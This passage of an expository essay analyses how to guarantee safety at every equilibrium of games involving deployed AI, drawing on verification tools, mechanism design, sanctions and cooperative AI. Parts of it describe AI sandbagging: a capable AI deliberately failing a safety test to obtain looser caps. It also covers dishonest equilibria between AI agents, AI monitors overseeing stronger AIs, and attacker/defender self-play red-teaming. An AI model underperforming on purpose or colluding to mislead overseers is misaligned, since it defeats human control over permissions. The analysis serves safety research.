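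A safety check searches for a violation, so the violation has to fit the form. "The AI keeps refusing requests" already fits. "The AI refuses a request at least once" fits if the model keeps a permanent record of refusals, because "a refusal is on record" stays true forever after the first refusal.

Nash equilibrium assumes that people predict one another's strategies correctly. *Verification with Common Knowledge of Rationality for Graph Games* (Nakanishi, Takata and Seki, 2024) assumes only that everyone is rational, that everyone knows this, that everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. This would suit a developer who doubts that people predict one another correctly, but checking seems to take more computation. When players choose their actions based only on the current situation, Nakanishi and colleagues' best upper bound for the new check is exponential time, while the Nash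 version is in a class just above NP and coNP.

### A counterexample is often shorter than a proof

A single unsafe equilibrium is enough to reject a policy, as the run was enough to reject the fund's open policy. In a two-player game, an unsafe equilibrium can be written as a list of strategies and fractions, and a computer can check that list quickly even if finding it took years.

A proof of safety has to rule out every unsafe combination, and few games allow a shortcut like the one for the capped policy. For the two-player games built from puzzles, a short proof of safety would also prove that the puzzle has no solution. If every unsolvable puzzle had such a short proof, NP and coNP would be the same class, which most computer scientists doubt.

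EVE's output shows the same asymmetry. EVE gives a counterexample when the answer is "no" but, as Gutierrez and colleagues explain, gives no strategies to inspect when the answer is "yes". An auditor then has to trust the program or write another one. Guaranteed safe AI requires a checkable proof, which a "yes" from EVE doesn't provide. To produce one, a verifier based on this method would need to record its reasoning at each step, and the record might be extremely long.

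A developer can respond by deploying only policies that have a short proof. This rules out some safe policies, but short proofs are also easier for outsiders to inspect. The restriction seems reasonable when there are several policies to choose from, as there were for the cap on payments.

### Games that are easy to check

Some games have structure that avoids the hard cases. In a two-player zero-sum game, each player gets the same payoff in every equilibrium. *Linear programming*, a standard method for maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints, finds these payoffs in polynomial time.

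In the guard and thief example, suppose now that the guard loses 3 if the jeweller's is robbed and 1 if the bakery is, and the thief gains the same amount. If the guard watches the jeweller's with probability $p$, the thief expects $3(1-p)$ from robbing the jeweller's and $p$ from robbing the bakery. The guard does best by making these equal, which gives $p = 3/4$ and an average loss of 0.75. The thief can guarantee an average gain of 0.75 by robbing the jeweller's with probability 1/4 and the bakery otherwise. Together, these two strategies are enough to prove that the average loss is exactly 0.75 at every equilibrium, without listing the equilibria.

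A similar argument works for games far too large to write down. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) train a language model to play both an attacker who writes prompts and a defender who answers them. Another model scores each answer between −1 and 1, and a plain refusal scores 0. The defender could always refuse, so its average score at equilibrium is at least 0. The attacker wants a low score, so if the defender's answer to any prompt scored below 0, the attacker would do better by switching to that prompt. This can't happen at equilibrium, so the defender's answer to every prompt must score at least 0, which counts as safe.

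This short proof covers every equilibrium, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that training is unlikely to reach an exact one. "Safe" also means only that the scoring model gives a passing score. The people who respond to a deployed AI are rarely just two perfect opponents, and the method doesn't extend to three players. This is because any two-player game, zero-sum or not, becomes a three-player zero-sum game if we add a player who makes no choices and whose payoff cancels out the others'.

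*Supermodular games* are closer to many social situations. In these games, players can order their strategies from low to high, and each has more reason to choose a higher one when the others do. Adopting a new technology is often like this. Suppose each of five clinics decides whether to share its waiting list with an AI that assigns appointments. A clinic that stays out gets 0. A clinic that joins gets 1, plus 1 for every other clinic that joins, minus its own cost.

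| Clinic | Cost | Others needed for joining to pay |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 1.5 | 1 |
| C | 2.5 | 2 |
| D | 4.5 | 4 |
| E | 4.5 | 4 |

We can find the lowest equilibrium by starting with no clinics and letting any clinic join that would gain from it. A joins because it gains even if no other clinic joins. B then joins, and so does C. D and E would each lose 0.5 by joining the other three, so the process stops with three clinics. We can find the highest equilibrium by starting with all five clinics. None of them gains by leaving, so all five stay.

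In a supermodular game, every equilibrium, including those in which players randomise, lies between the lowest and the highest. A, B and C therefore join at every equilibrium. A specification that requires at least three clinics to take part holds, but one that requires at least four fails because only three join at the lowest equilibrium. For 1,000 clinics, the upward process takes at most about a million simple checks instead of $2^{1000}$.

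The steps of the process also prove its conclusion, because joining is best for A whatever the others do, for B if A joins, and for C if A and B join. The conclusion therefore holds for any clinics that are rational and expect the others to be rational, even if they never agree on an equilibrium. The capped fund is supermodular too, because an investor loses less by asking when more of the others ask. For the fund, both processes end with nobody asking.

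This method doesn't work for traffic on two roads, where each driver wants to avoid the road the others choose. It is also less useful for specifications that don't simply require more or less of something. For example, if the clinics' system broke down with exactly four members, the verifier would have to check the equilibria between the two extremes.

For other games, the verifier can check all coarse correlated equilibria, a wider set that includes every Nash equilibrium and also describes no-regret learners. Each one assigns probabilities to combinations of strategies so that nobody gains by committing to a fixed strategy. These conditions are linear in the probabilities, so a linear program can find the highest probability of an unsafe outcome at any equilibrium in the set.

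We can do this by hand for the crossing where drivers may jump the light. The linear program has nine unknowns, one for each combination of slow, fast and jumping. Consider what would happen if a driver switched to always driving fast. The driver would lose 1 on mornings when both would have been slow, gain 1 on mornings when the driver would have jumped, and lose nothing on any other morning. The switch brings no gain overall only if both are slow at least as often as this driver jumps. The same is true of the other driver, so

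$$P(\text{someone jumps}) \ \leq\ 2\,P(\text{both slow}) \ \leq\ 2\,\big(1 - P(\text{someone jumps})\big).$$

Someone therefore jumps on at most two thirds of mornings. The drivers reach this limit if both drive slowly on a third of mornings and, on the rest, take turns jumping while the other drives fast. Neither then gains by committing to a fixed strategy.

Linear programs always have short proofs like this one, because some weighted sum of the constraints gives the best possible limit. The verifier can publish the weights, and an auditor only has to add up the weighted inequalities. The difficulty is that the program needs one unknown per combination. Symmetry reduces the fund to eleven unknowns, but fifty investors who all differ would need $10^{15}$. The limit may also be looser than necessary for people who do reach a Nash equilibrium. At the crossing, no driver jumps at any Nash equilibrium,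 but the linear program only guarantees that jumping happens on at most two thirds of mornings.

### What existing tools have managed

Gutierrez and colleagues timed EVE on two standard problems from distributed computing, using a desktop computer with 8 GB of memory and stopping any run after two hours. In the gossip problem, computers that store copies of the same data choose between serving customers and exchanging updates, and each one's goal is to keep exchanging updates. EVE checked whether at least one computer keeps returning to serving customers at every equilibrium. In the replica problem, computers vote on who may use a data item, and EVE checked whether every computer keeps getting access at every equilibrium.

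| Problem | Players | States | Transitions | Time to check every equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gossip | 4 | 16 | 81 | 1.4 seconds |
| Gossip | 5 | 32 | 243 | 26 seconds |
| Gossip | 6 | 64 | 729 | 5.6 minutes |
| Gossip | 7 | 128 | 2,187 | more than 2 hours |
| Replica | 6 | 7 | 256 | 16 seconds |
| Replica | 7 | 8 | 576 | 1.7 minutes |
| Replica | 8 | 9 | 1,280 | 12 minutes |

The two competing tools were slower. On the gossip problem with four players, PRALINE took about nine minutes and MCMAS almost an hour, and neither finished with five players. Adding a sixth player made EVE's check take thirteen times longer, so even a computer ten times as fast might not handle one more player in the same time. EVE spends most of its time translating the goals and the model into a simpler kind of game, which it can then solve fairly quickly, so simpler goals would help more than faster hardware.

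*Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making* (2022) describes how PRISM-games, a tool for games that involve chance, instead finds equilibria that are best by some measure, such as the players' total payoff. The tool uses linear programming to find the correlated equilibria with the highest total payoff. For Nash equilibria with more than two players, it has to go through the supports and solve nonlinear problems. In one case study, two to four users send data over a shared channel, where simultaneous messages may collide. In the equilibrium with the highest total payoff, they take turns.

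A safety verifier must find the worst equilibrium. Users who can take turns might also have an equilibrium in which they collide often, and a tool that reports only the best equilibrium would miss it.

*Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) extends PRISM-games to cases where the modeller knows only a range for each probability, such as a 5 to 10 percent chance that a message gets lost. He and Parker report that in zero-sum games, verification with these ranges takes about as long as ordinary verification. In other games, the tool looks for combinations of strategies that are equilibria for every value in the range, and picks the one with the highest total payoff under the worst values.

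That suits a designer who can recommend strategies to the players. It is the wrong set for an all-equilibria guarantee, because even if a combination is an equilibrium for only one value in the range, people may reach it if that value is the true one. He and Parker note that there may be no combination that is an equilibrium for every value, even if each separate game has one. A safety verifier should collect the equilibria for each value and check them all.

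These experiments all study systems far smaller than a city's traffic or a national pension fund. For systems of that size, the realistic ways to check every equilibrium are to use symmetry, a special structure such as supermodularity, or a general argument like the one for the capped fund.

### What AI-assisted proof search could change

An AI system could help find such arguments. It might find that a game is supermodular after reordering the strategies, propose useful weights for a linear program, or suggest a simpler policy whose safety is easier to prove. Nobody would have to trust the AI, because a small, well-tested program can check each step of the AI's proof. The AI could also search for unsafe equilibria, though failing to find one would not prove that the policy is safe.

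The hardness results still apply, because they cover every algorithm, including neural networks. If some safe policies have only extremely long proofs, a better search can't help, since even writing those proofs down would take too long. Energy goals are worse still, because under any fixed and reliable set of proof rules, some games that are safe at every Nash equilibrium have no proof. If a program could find a proof for every safe game, running it alongside the search for unsafe equilibria would settle every case, which is impossible.

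Worst-case results don't show that the games developers face in practice are hard to check, and developers can choose policies that make checking easier. A useful rule would be to search for a proof for a fixed amount of time and reject any policy that doesn't have a checkable one by then. With better AI, this rule would reject fewer safe policies without being any more likely to pass an unsafe one.

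## Changing the rules so that every equilibrium is safe

A developer whose policy fails verification can look for a better one, as happened when the cap of two payments replaced the fund's open policy. Economists call the general task *mechanism design*. The designer starts with the outcomes they want and works out rules under which self-interested people will produce them. Unlike a verifier, who takes the game as given, the designer chooses it, but both have to deal with multiple equilibria.

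### Honesty is only one of the equilibria

The right outcome often depends on something that only the players know. Suppose an AI decides how much water to release from a reservoir to three farms. A town relies on the same reservoir, so the specification requires a low release in a dry year and a high release in a normal one. The farmers can tell which kind of year it is, but the AI can't. These are each farmer's payoffs:

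| | Low release | High release |
|---|---|---|
| **Dry year** | 3 | 4 |
| **Normal year** | 2 | 6 |

The AI could ask all three farmers what kind of year it is and believe the majority. If everyone tells the truth, no farmer can change the result by lying alone, so honesty is an equilibrium. But all three saying "normal" every year is also an equilibrium. In a dry year, each farmer gets 4 from this lie instead of 3, and the town runs out of water.

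The *revelation principle* explains why designers often settle for rules like these. For any equilibrium of any set of rules, the designer can build a machine that asks people for their private information and plays their equilibrium strategies for them. Someone who lies to the machine gets a result they could have had under the original rules by acting as if their information were different. They wouldn't have gained by doing that, so they don't gain by lying. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, and it leads to the same outcome as the original equilibrium.

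A designer who wants to know what any rules could achieve at *some* equilibrium therefore only has to consider rules under which people are asked for honest reports. But the machine may have bad equilibria that the original rules did not. It offers only the choices people make in the good equilibrium, and the choices it leaves out may have given somebody a reason to abandon a bad equilibrium.

### When rules can exclude every bad equilibrium

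*Full implementation* means designing rules so that every equilibrium gives an acceptable outcome. In the 1970s, the economist Eric Maskin identified a condition that makes this possible or impossible. Let $f(\theta)$ be the outcome the designer wants in situation $\theta$, and let $u_i(b, \theta)$ be person $i$'s payoff from outcome $b$ in that situation. *Maskin monotonicity* requires that if $f(\theta) = a$ and

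$$u_i(b, \theta') > u_i(a, \theta') \ \text{ only if } \ u_i(b, \theta) > u_i(a, \theta), \quad \text{for every person } i \text{ and outcome } b,$$

then $f(\theta') = a$ as well. In words, if the designer wants $a$ in one situation, and nobody in the other situation prefers anything to $a$ that they didn't prefer to it before, then the designer must want $a$ there too.

Rules can't work without this condition. If the rules lead to $a$ in situation $\theta$, some equilibrium produces it. In situation $\theta'$, nobody has a new reason to leave that equilibrium, so it remains an equilibrium and produces $a$, even if $a$ is unacceptable there.

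The reservoir violates the condition because every farmer prefers a high release in both kinds of year. So any way of voting on the release has the same equilibria in a dry year as in a normal one, and the AI can't tell from the votes whether the year is dry.

A fee solves the problem. Suppose each farmer requests a low or a high release, and the AI picks one request at random and follows it. If it follows a request for a high release, the farmer who made it pays 2. In a dry year, that farmer would end up with 4 − 2 = 2, which is worse than the 3 from a low release. In a normal year, the farmer would get 6 − 2 = 4, which is better than the 2 from a low release. A request matters only if the AI picks it, so each farmer's best request doesn't depend on what the others request. In the only equilibrium, all three farmers request a low release in a dry year and a high one in a normal year. Any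 fee between 1 and 4 works, because it makes the farmers' ranking of low and high releases change with the weather.

Maskin also showed that monotonicity is nearly enough. With three or more people, suitable rules exist if the designer also accepts any outcome that everyone, or everyone but one person, ranks first. But the general proof uses strange rules. Each person names a whole number, and when their reports disagree in certain ways, whoever named the highest number gets their favourite outcome. Such a disagreement usually can't be an equilibrium, because somebody would want to name a higher number. This eliminates the bad equilibria in theory, but it is hard to believe that real people in such a contest would end up at the good one. The fee is much more convincing because each farmer has a best choice whatever the others do.

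### Promises that may cost nothing

Many designers can't rewrite the rules. *K-Implementation* (2011), by Monderer and Tennenholtz, studies what an outside sponsor can achieve just by promising payments. The sponsor sees what the players do and can pay them extra for it, but can't fine them, remove any of their strategies or force them to do anything. The players have to believe the sponsor will pay.

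The method assumes only that people avoid dominated strategies. The promises *implement* a set of wanted combinations if people who avoid dominated strategies always choose a combination in that set. In a *k-implementation*, the sponsor never has to pay such people more than $k$ in total.

For example, suppose a sponsor promises that every investor in the fund who waits will end up with at least 1.01. Under the open policy, an investor who asks for money never gets more than 1, so waiting is now better whatever the others do, and the run is no longer an equilibrium. When everybody waits, the fund pays each investor 1.5 and the sponsor pays nothing, so this is a 0-implementation. Deposit insurance works on the same principle.

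If the combination of actions a sponsor wants is already an equilibrium, the sponsor can always remove the unwanted equilibria without paying anything. It promises a large payment to anyone who keeps to the wanted combination while others don't, and nobody collects if everyone keeps to it. To make a new combination an equilibrium, the sponsor has to pay each player at least what that player would gain by being the only one to deviate.

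The promise costs nothing if investors are rational, but if eight of them panic and ask for their money, the fund is empty and the sponsor owes the other two 2.02. The AI has also sold all ten units, so the promise, unlike the cap, doesn't keep early sales within the limit. The withdrawals in the priority-account experiment suggest that this danger is realistic. The run also becomes an equilibrium again if investors think the sponsor is less than about 79 percent likely to pay.

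Finding the cheapest promises can be difficult in larger games. The sponsor must make every unwanted strategy worse than some wanted one, and letting some of the wanted strategies become unattractive too may lower the cost. *Game Implementation* (2022) conjectures that the general problem is in NP, but notes that nobody has published a proof.

### Agents that can hide their abilities

Mechanism designers usually assume that they know what the players can do. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) drop this assumption for AI agents in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*. An agent's *type* $t$ describes what it wants, what it believes, which actions it can take and what it can find out. The designer doesn't know the type. The agent first makes a report, such as its score on a safety test, and the designer then sets rewards or permissions based on the report. The agent may then learn more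 about the situation before it chooses an action.

A capable agent can fail a test on purpose, but a less capable one can't pass a test that is too hard for it. Agents can therefore hide ability but not fake it. Let $C(t)$ be the set of types that an agent of type $t$ could pass for. Bergemann and colleagues prove a revelation principle for this setting. Anything the designer can achieve at an equilibrium is also achievable with rules that ask agents for their type and recommend what to do, such that

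$$U_t(\text{report } t, \text{ obey}) \ \geq\ U_t(\text{report } \hat t, \text{ act by plan } d) \quad \text{for every } \hat t \in C(t) \text{ and every feasible plan } d.$$

Here $U_t$ is the agent's expected payoff, including rewards. The condition covers lying and disobedience together, because an agent might pretend to be weak to get looser rules and then break them. The proof uses the same kind of machine as before, but also assumes that more capable agents can send every message that less capable ones can, so that any lie to the machine was already possible under the original rules.

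One application is *sandbagging*, deliberately underperforming on a test. An AI observes a number $\theta$, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and chooses an action. The human wants the action to equal $\theta$ and loses the square of any difference. The AI aims for $\theta + b$, where $b$ is its bias. The designer can only set a cap on the action. If the designer knows the bias, the best cap is $1 - b$, or the AI's highest possible action if that is lower.

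Suppose there are two equally likely types of AI:

| | Highest possible action | Bias | Best cap if the designer knows the type |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Less capable AI** | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| **More capable AI** | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

If the designer used these caps, the more capable AI would fail the test on purpose to get the looser cap. The designer's best option is to give both types the same cap, about 0.71, which makes the test useless. If we swap the biases, the best caps are 0.6 for the less capable AI and 0.9 for the more capable one. Now the more capable AI has no reason to hide its ability and the less capable one can't pass the test, so the designer does as well as if the types were public.

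Bergemann and colleagues point out that AI companies tie permissions to test results. In their analysis, whether this works depends on whether more capable systems are more or less biased. The designer has to know which is true in advance, and may not be able to tell from the test scores alone.

### The guarantee that is still missing

The revelation principle of Bergemann and colleagues ensures only that the wanted outcome is one of the possible equilibria. They describe robust full implementation, which is essentially the guarantee a safety verifier needs, as "important and left for future work", and add that it could help to deter collusion among agents. Its absence matters little with a single agent, whose best choice doesn't depend on anyone else's, but it can matter a great deal with several agents, as one of their examples illustrates.

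In this example, the state of the world is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In state 1, two AI agents both see a high signal. In state 0, one of them, chosen at random, sees a low signal and the other a high one. The human wants both agents to choose the action that matches the state, but each agent prefers action 1. The rules tell both to choose 1 if both report a high signal, and 0 otherwise. They forbid every other action and cancel the agents' preference for 1. What remains is a score, a positive multiple of the numbers below, for how well an agent's report predicts the other's:

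| | Other agent reports high | Other agent reports low |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent reports high** | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| **Agent reports low** | 1 | −1 |

If the other agent is honest, an agent with a high signal expects 5/9 from honesty and 1/3 from lying. An agent with a low signal expects 1 from honesty and 7/9 from lying. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, and the human always gets the right action.

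But the same scores also have dishonest equilibria. Suppose one agent always reports high and the other always reports low, whatever they see. Neither gains by switching, and both choose action 0 even in state 1. In another equilibrium, each agent ignores its signal and reports high with probability 5/6. Both then choose action 1 about 69 percent of the time, even in state 0. Each agent's average score is 2/3, the same as if both were honest, so the agents have no reason to prefer the honest equilibrium.

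Bergemann and colleagues prove that the equilibrium is unique in two special cases. In one, two agents have opposing biases, and the designer knows exactly how one bias determines the other. Suppose one agent wants to act 0.3 above the right level and the other 0.3 below it. A penalty of 4.5 times the squared difference between their actions reduces each agent's error to 0.03, and the game has only one equilibrium. But if both agents are biased upwards by 0.3, they agree, so the penalty is zero and both are wrong by 0.3.

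In the other case, a weak AI monitor knows the bias of a stronger AI and chooses the stronger AI's rewards from a menu. The human knows only a limit on the monitor's own bias. With the right menu, the monitor's best choice is always the one that corrects the stronger AI exactly, because a wrong choice is very bad for the monitor. In one version, if the monitor understates the bias by 0.1, the stronger AI takes action 1.8 in a tenth of all cases, although the human never wants more than 1. This deters a rational monitor, but an honest mistake also leads to extreme actions that the human badly wants to avoid. A specification that forbids such actions under all behaviours would therefore rule out this menu.

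Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, extends the framework to lasting relationships. An AI's conduct can then affect what the designer later authorises it to do, which gives the designer another way to reward good behaviour. Tian proves a revelation principle for this setting too. It again makes honesty and obedience an equilibrium, but repeated interaction between patient agents often creates many other equilibria.

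### Sanctions for AI agents

In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) propose governing groups of AI agents from the outside, without relying on what the agents want. A public document lists what is forbidden. Software compares the agents' logged actions with the list and moves offenders between standings such as "warned", "fined" and "suspended". The aim is to make compliance each agent's dominant strategy.

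In their model, an agent's payoff $u_i(a)$ becomes $u_i(a) - S_i(a)$, where $S_i(a)$ is the sanction for breaking the rules. They prove that if the sanction is larger than anything an agent could gain by being the only one to break the rules, then the best joint outcome is a Nash equilibrium. This guarantee is weaker than making compliance a dominant strategy, because it doesn't cover cases where others break the rules too.

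Suppose two AI agents share a computer, and each can respect or ignore a limit on its use:

| | B respects the limit | B ignores the limit |
|---|---|---|
| **A respects the limit** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A ignores the limit** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

An agent gains 1 by ignoring the limit alone, so a sanction of 1.5 meets the condition. Respecting the limit together is now an equilibrium, since an agent who broke it alone would get 3.5 instead of 4. But mutual violation is still an equilibrium too, since each agent gets 0.5 and one who switched to respecting the limit would get 0. To make compliance dominant, the sanction has to exceed 2, the most an agent can gain by ignoring the limit whatever the other does. If monitoring catches only half of all violations, the sanction has to exceed 4.

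Pierucci and colleagues argue that their approach scales well because the designer has to check the rules only once, whereas the work of inspecting every pair of agents for harmful interactions grows with the square of the number of agents. This advantage holds if a single sanction outweighs every possible gain from breaking a rule, however many agents there are. But the gain may grow as more agents join, and then the designer has to check the sanction again.

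*Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* proves a stronger result for one model of a large population. If the environment meets a threshold condition, the safe outcome is the only equilibrium, whatever values the agents' own parameters take.

### How language models respond to new rules

In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds of rules on language models. They turned entries from a database of AI risks into 1,535 scenarios, each structured as a simple two-player game. In one scenario, two defence ministers separately decide whether to limit autonomous weapons. Each of 15 models played both sides. The models chose the actions with the highest total payoff in 61 percent of all cases, but in only 47 percent of those built on the prisoner's dilemma.

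For six of the models, the researchers then added one of five mechanisms to each scenario:

- The players exchange messages that don't bind them.
- The players sign binding contracts.
- A trusted mediator privately recommends an action to each player.
- The players sign contracts with penalties for breaking them.
- The players receive payments that depend on what they do.

Without a mechanism, these six models reached the best total payoff 62 percent of the time. Every mechanism raised the average, with gains ranging from 3 percentage points for binding contracts to 31 for the mediator.

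Some mechanisms made outcomes worse in particular games. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each would rather go straight while the other swerves, but they crash if both go straight. Both went straight in 6 percent of cases with no mechanism, 26 percent with messages, and 38 percent with contracts. Cobben and colleagues explain that models often went straight when told that the other side would swerve. That is the best response for one player, but the two crash if both reason that way.

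These results are weak evidence of how people would behave, because all the players were language models. The mechanisms were only text added to the prompt, so the experiment measured how models respond to a description of a contract or penalty rather than to a real one. Wording can also matter a lot. When the researchers stated the payoffs as numbers, equilibrium play in the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken rose by 7.7 points on average, while choices with the best total payoff fell by 10.6 points. Even with the mediator, which was a large improvement, about 7 percent of cases didn't reach the best result. That figure is an average over observed choices, so it doesn't show that the remaining equilibria are safe.

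### What a designer must control, know and enforce

Unlike training agents to care about one another, changing the rules does not alter what the players want. But it requires more control over the interaction than verification does.

| Approach | What the designer must control | What the designer must know | What the designer must enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifying a policy | The AI's own behaviour | The players, their options and their payoffs | The AI's policy |
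| Promising payments | Payments to the players | What each player did, and how much each could gain by acting differently | Payment of whatever the sponsor promised |
| Imposing sanctions | Fines or permissions | Who broke the rules, and the most anyone could gain by it | Detection, judgement and punishment |
| Full implementation | The whole procedure that leads to an outcome | How people's preferences differ between situations | Every outcome, including those that should never occur |

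All of these approaches require knowing people's payoffs. The reservoir fee works because farmers value a high release 1 more than a low one in a dry year and 4 more in a normal year. If the true difference in a dry year is 2.2, a fee of 2 is too low, and every farmer requests a high release. A designer can choose rules that leave room for error. A fee of 2.5 works as long as the designer's estimate of each difference is off by less than 1.5.

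The company that deploys an AI usually controls very little of the game around it. The operator of the crossing's signals can change when the lights turn green, but it can't fine drivers or lower the speed limit. A hospital can decide how its AI chooses between suppliers, but competition authorities decide what happens to suppliers who fix prices. The reservoir's operator could charge the farmers only if the law or a contract allowed it. These limits are reasonable, since few people would want a software company to have the power to punish them in order to prove its AI safe.

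The fund's manager has more freedom, because investors accept the cap when they join. But anyone who might need cash before maturity would probably choose another fund. The cap therefore changes who the players are, and the verifier has to use the payoffs of the investors who still join. The manager also can't control the bets investors make elsewhere.

In practice, most deployers design only their own part of the game. If the crossing's signals fail verification because both drivers might come fast, the operator can hold the green light for slow cars. It can only ask the council for a speed camera, and until one is installed, the verifier has to check the signals without it.

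## Making the participants better at cooperating

When some of the players are AI agents, developers can change the players as well as the rules. For example, if both cars at the crossing drove themselves, their makers could have each car signal to the other that it was approaching slowly. *Cooperative AI* is the research programme that tries to give agents such abilities.

Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, proposed the name for AI research that helps people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. They describe four capabilities, which they illustrate with traffic:

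- Understanding means knowing what others want, believe and can do. A car should consider whether a pedestrian who is looking at a phone has noticed it.
- Communication includes warning the cars behind about debris on the road.
- Commitment makes promises credible. A driver may let another car cut in only if it commits to moving on and not staying in the lane.
- Institutions are norms and formal rules that support cooperation, such as a congestion charge.

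Much of this research concerns *mixed-motive* situations, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* says such situations are becoming more common, citing a 2025 report on multi-agent risks by Hammond and colleagues. A chatbot mostly shares its user's aim, but agents acting for different users often have different aims.

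### New abilities can add equilibria

Better communication doesn't necessarily help a policy pass verification. Suppose the drivers at the crossing can exchange messages under the first signal policy. In one equilibrium, both promise to come slowly and keep their promise. But promises have no effect if nobody believes them, so it is also an equilibrium for both drivers to ignore the messages and drive fast, and the policy still fails.

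Commitment has a similar effect. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a known solution to the prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a program that can read the other's. If both submit "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, otherwise defect", they cooperate, and neither gains by submitting anything else. But two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) notes that many kinds of commitment lead to folk theorems like the one for repeated games, so they allow a similarly wide range of equilibria.

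*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* describes cooperation as a process of equilibrium selection. On that view, cooperative AI succeeds if agents usually reach a good equilibrium. A guarantee for every equilibrium must also cover equilibria they rarely reach.

### Improving a game without predicting it

One idea from cooperative AI does not require predicting the equilibrium. Oesterheld and Conitzer call a change to a game a *safe Pareto improvement* if it is certain to make no player worse off, even though nobody knows how either version will be played.

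In their main example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert, and each sends a delegate to decide whether to demand it or refrain. By default both bring an army, because an armed country can invade an unarmed one. If both demand the desert, they go to war. The countries could instead tell their delegates to leave the armies at home but treat a clash of demands as if it were as bad as a war. The table gives country A's payoff first.

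| A and B | With armies | Without armies, as the delegates score it | Without armies, for the countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| A demands, B refrains | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| A refrains, B demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both refrain | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The delegates face the same numbers with and without armies, so they should make the same choices. If they would have started a war, they now have a harmless quarrel, and each country gets 1 instead of −3. Otherwise, the countries get the same as before. The armed game has, for example, an equilibrium in which each delegate makes a demand with probability 1/4, so war breaks out one time in sixteen. The change raises each country's average payoff in that equilibrium from 0.75 to 1.

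To state this exactly, let $\Pi(G)$ be the outcome the delegates would produce in game $G$. A game $G'$ is a safe Pareto improvement on $G$ if

$$u_i(\Pi(G')) \ \geq\ u_i(\Pi(G)) \quad \text{for every player } i, \text{ with certainty.}$$

Here $u_i$ is the player's real payoff, not the one the delegate works with. The argument needs two assumptions about the delegates. They never use a strategy that is always worse than another, and removing such strategies doesn't change how they play. They also play *isomorphic* games in the same way. Two games are isomorphic if there is a renaming $\Phi$ of the strategies, with a positive number $m_i$ and a constant $b_i$ for each player, such that

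$$v_i(a) = m_i\, v_i'(\Phi(a)) + b_i \quad \text{for every combination of strategies } a,$$

where $v_i$ and $v_i'$ are the payoffs the delegates work with in the two games. In the desert, $\Phi$ turns "demand with an army" into "demand without one", $m_i$ is 1 and $b_i$ is 0.

Neither assumption requires the delegates to reach an equilibrium, so the improvement still holds if a war starts because both delegates misjudge each other. An all-equilibria guarantee would not cover that case.

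Each country has to make its instruction conditional on the other giving a matching one, or the other could send an army against unarmed opponents. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that if the original game gives each player at least the minimum the others could hold them to, the players can reach any safe Pareto improvement at some equilibrium of the game in which they choose their instructions. This result again concerns only one equilibrium, because the countries could also fail to coordinate their instructions.

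AI agents might build such improvements themselves. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes programs that "renegotiate". They compute the outcome they would reach by default and, if it is inefficient, replace it with one that is better for everyone.

### Would people play both games alike?

The assumption about isomorphic games is doubtful for people. Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge that labels and context can affect which equilibrium players choose, and they leave such games aside. In the journal version, they also assume that delegates have no conflicting interests of their own. A human delegate who fears war but not a quarrel might refrain from making a demand in the armed game but make one in the unarmed game. If the other delegate refrains in both, the other country's payoff falls from 1 to 0, so the change wasn't safe.

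AI delegates that only maximise the payoffs they receive would fit the assumption better. Current language models don't fully behave this way, since Cobben and colleagues found that stating the payoffs as numbers changed the models' choices.

### Better than the default can still be unsafe

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, extend the idea to someone who chooses which game others will play, such as an AI developer comparing two policies. Oesterheld and Conitzer present safe improvements as a complement to comparing games by their worst equilibrium, the approach used in full implementation and the price of anarchy.

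The fund's cap is a safe Pareto improvement for the investors. No investor can get more than 1.5 under the open policy, and with the cap everybody waits and gets 1.5. The developer can therefore prove that the cap leaves no investor worse off, without having to predict whether the open policy would have led to a run. Here the relative guarantee happens to come with an absolute one, because nobody asks and the AI keeps both rules.

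That is not true in general. Sauerberg and Oesterheld analyse a version of Chicken in which two players who both dare get −9 each. In the improved version, called a *token game*, the players first choose between symbolic moves, such as words on a piece of paper, which determine what they have committed in advance to do in reality. If both choose "dare" in the token game, each gets −2 on average, because they then randomise between both swerving, which gives each player 3, and both really daring, which happens with probability 5/12. In a second example, the payoffs after two dares improve only from −9 and −9 to −6 and −9, so one player gains nothing in the worst case.

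Both improved games would violate a specification that forbids crashes or any loss greater than 1. If the original game keeps everyone above a certain payoff however the delegates play it, the improved game does too, but the improvement is not guaranteed to create such a floor where the original has none.

Another of their schemes deliberately keeps the losses in place. In a symmetric version of Chicken, the best total payoff is 6, but if both players dare, the total is −18. Before playing the token game, the players sell an investor a security that pays 24 if both choose "dare". If they do, they get the total of 6 instead of the real crash but pay the investor 24, which leaves each with −9. Splitting a sale price of 2/3 raises that to about −8.67. Keeping the penalty preserves the original incentives, and the sale price makes both players slightly better off than by default. Sauerberg and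 Oesterheld have to assume that the investor can't influence the game, because an investor who could would have the same kind of motive as the outsider who bets that the fund's AI will refuse a request.

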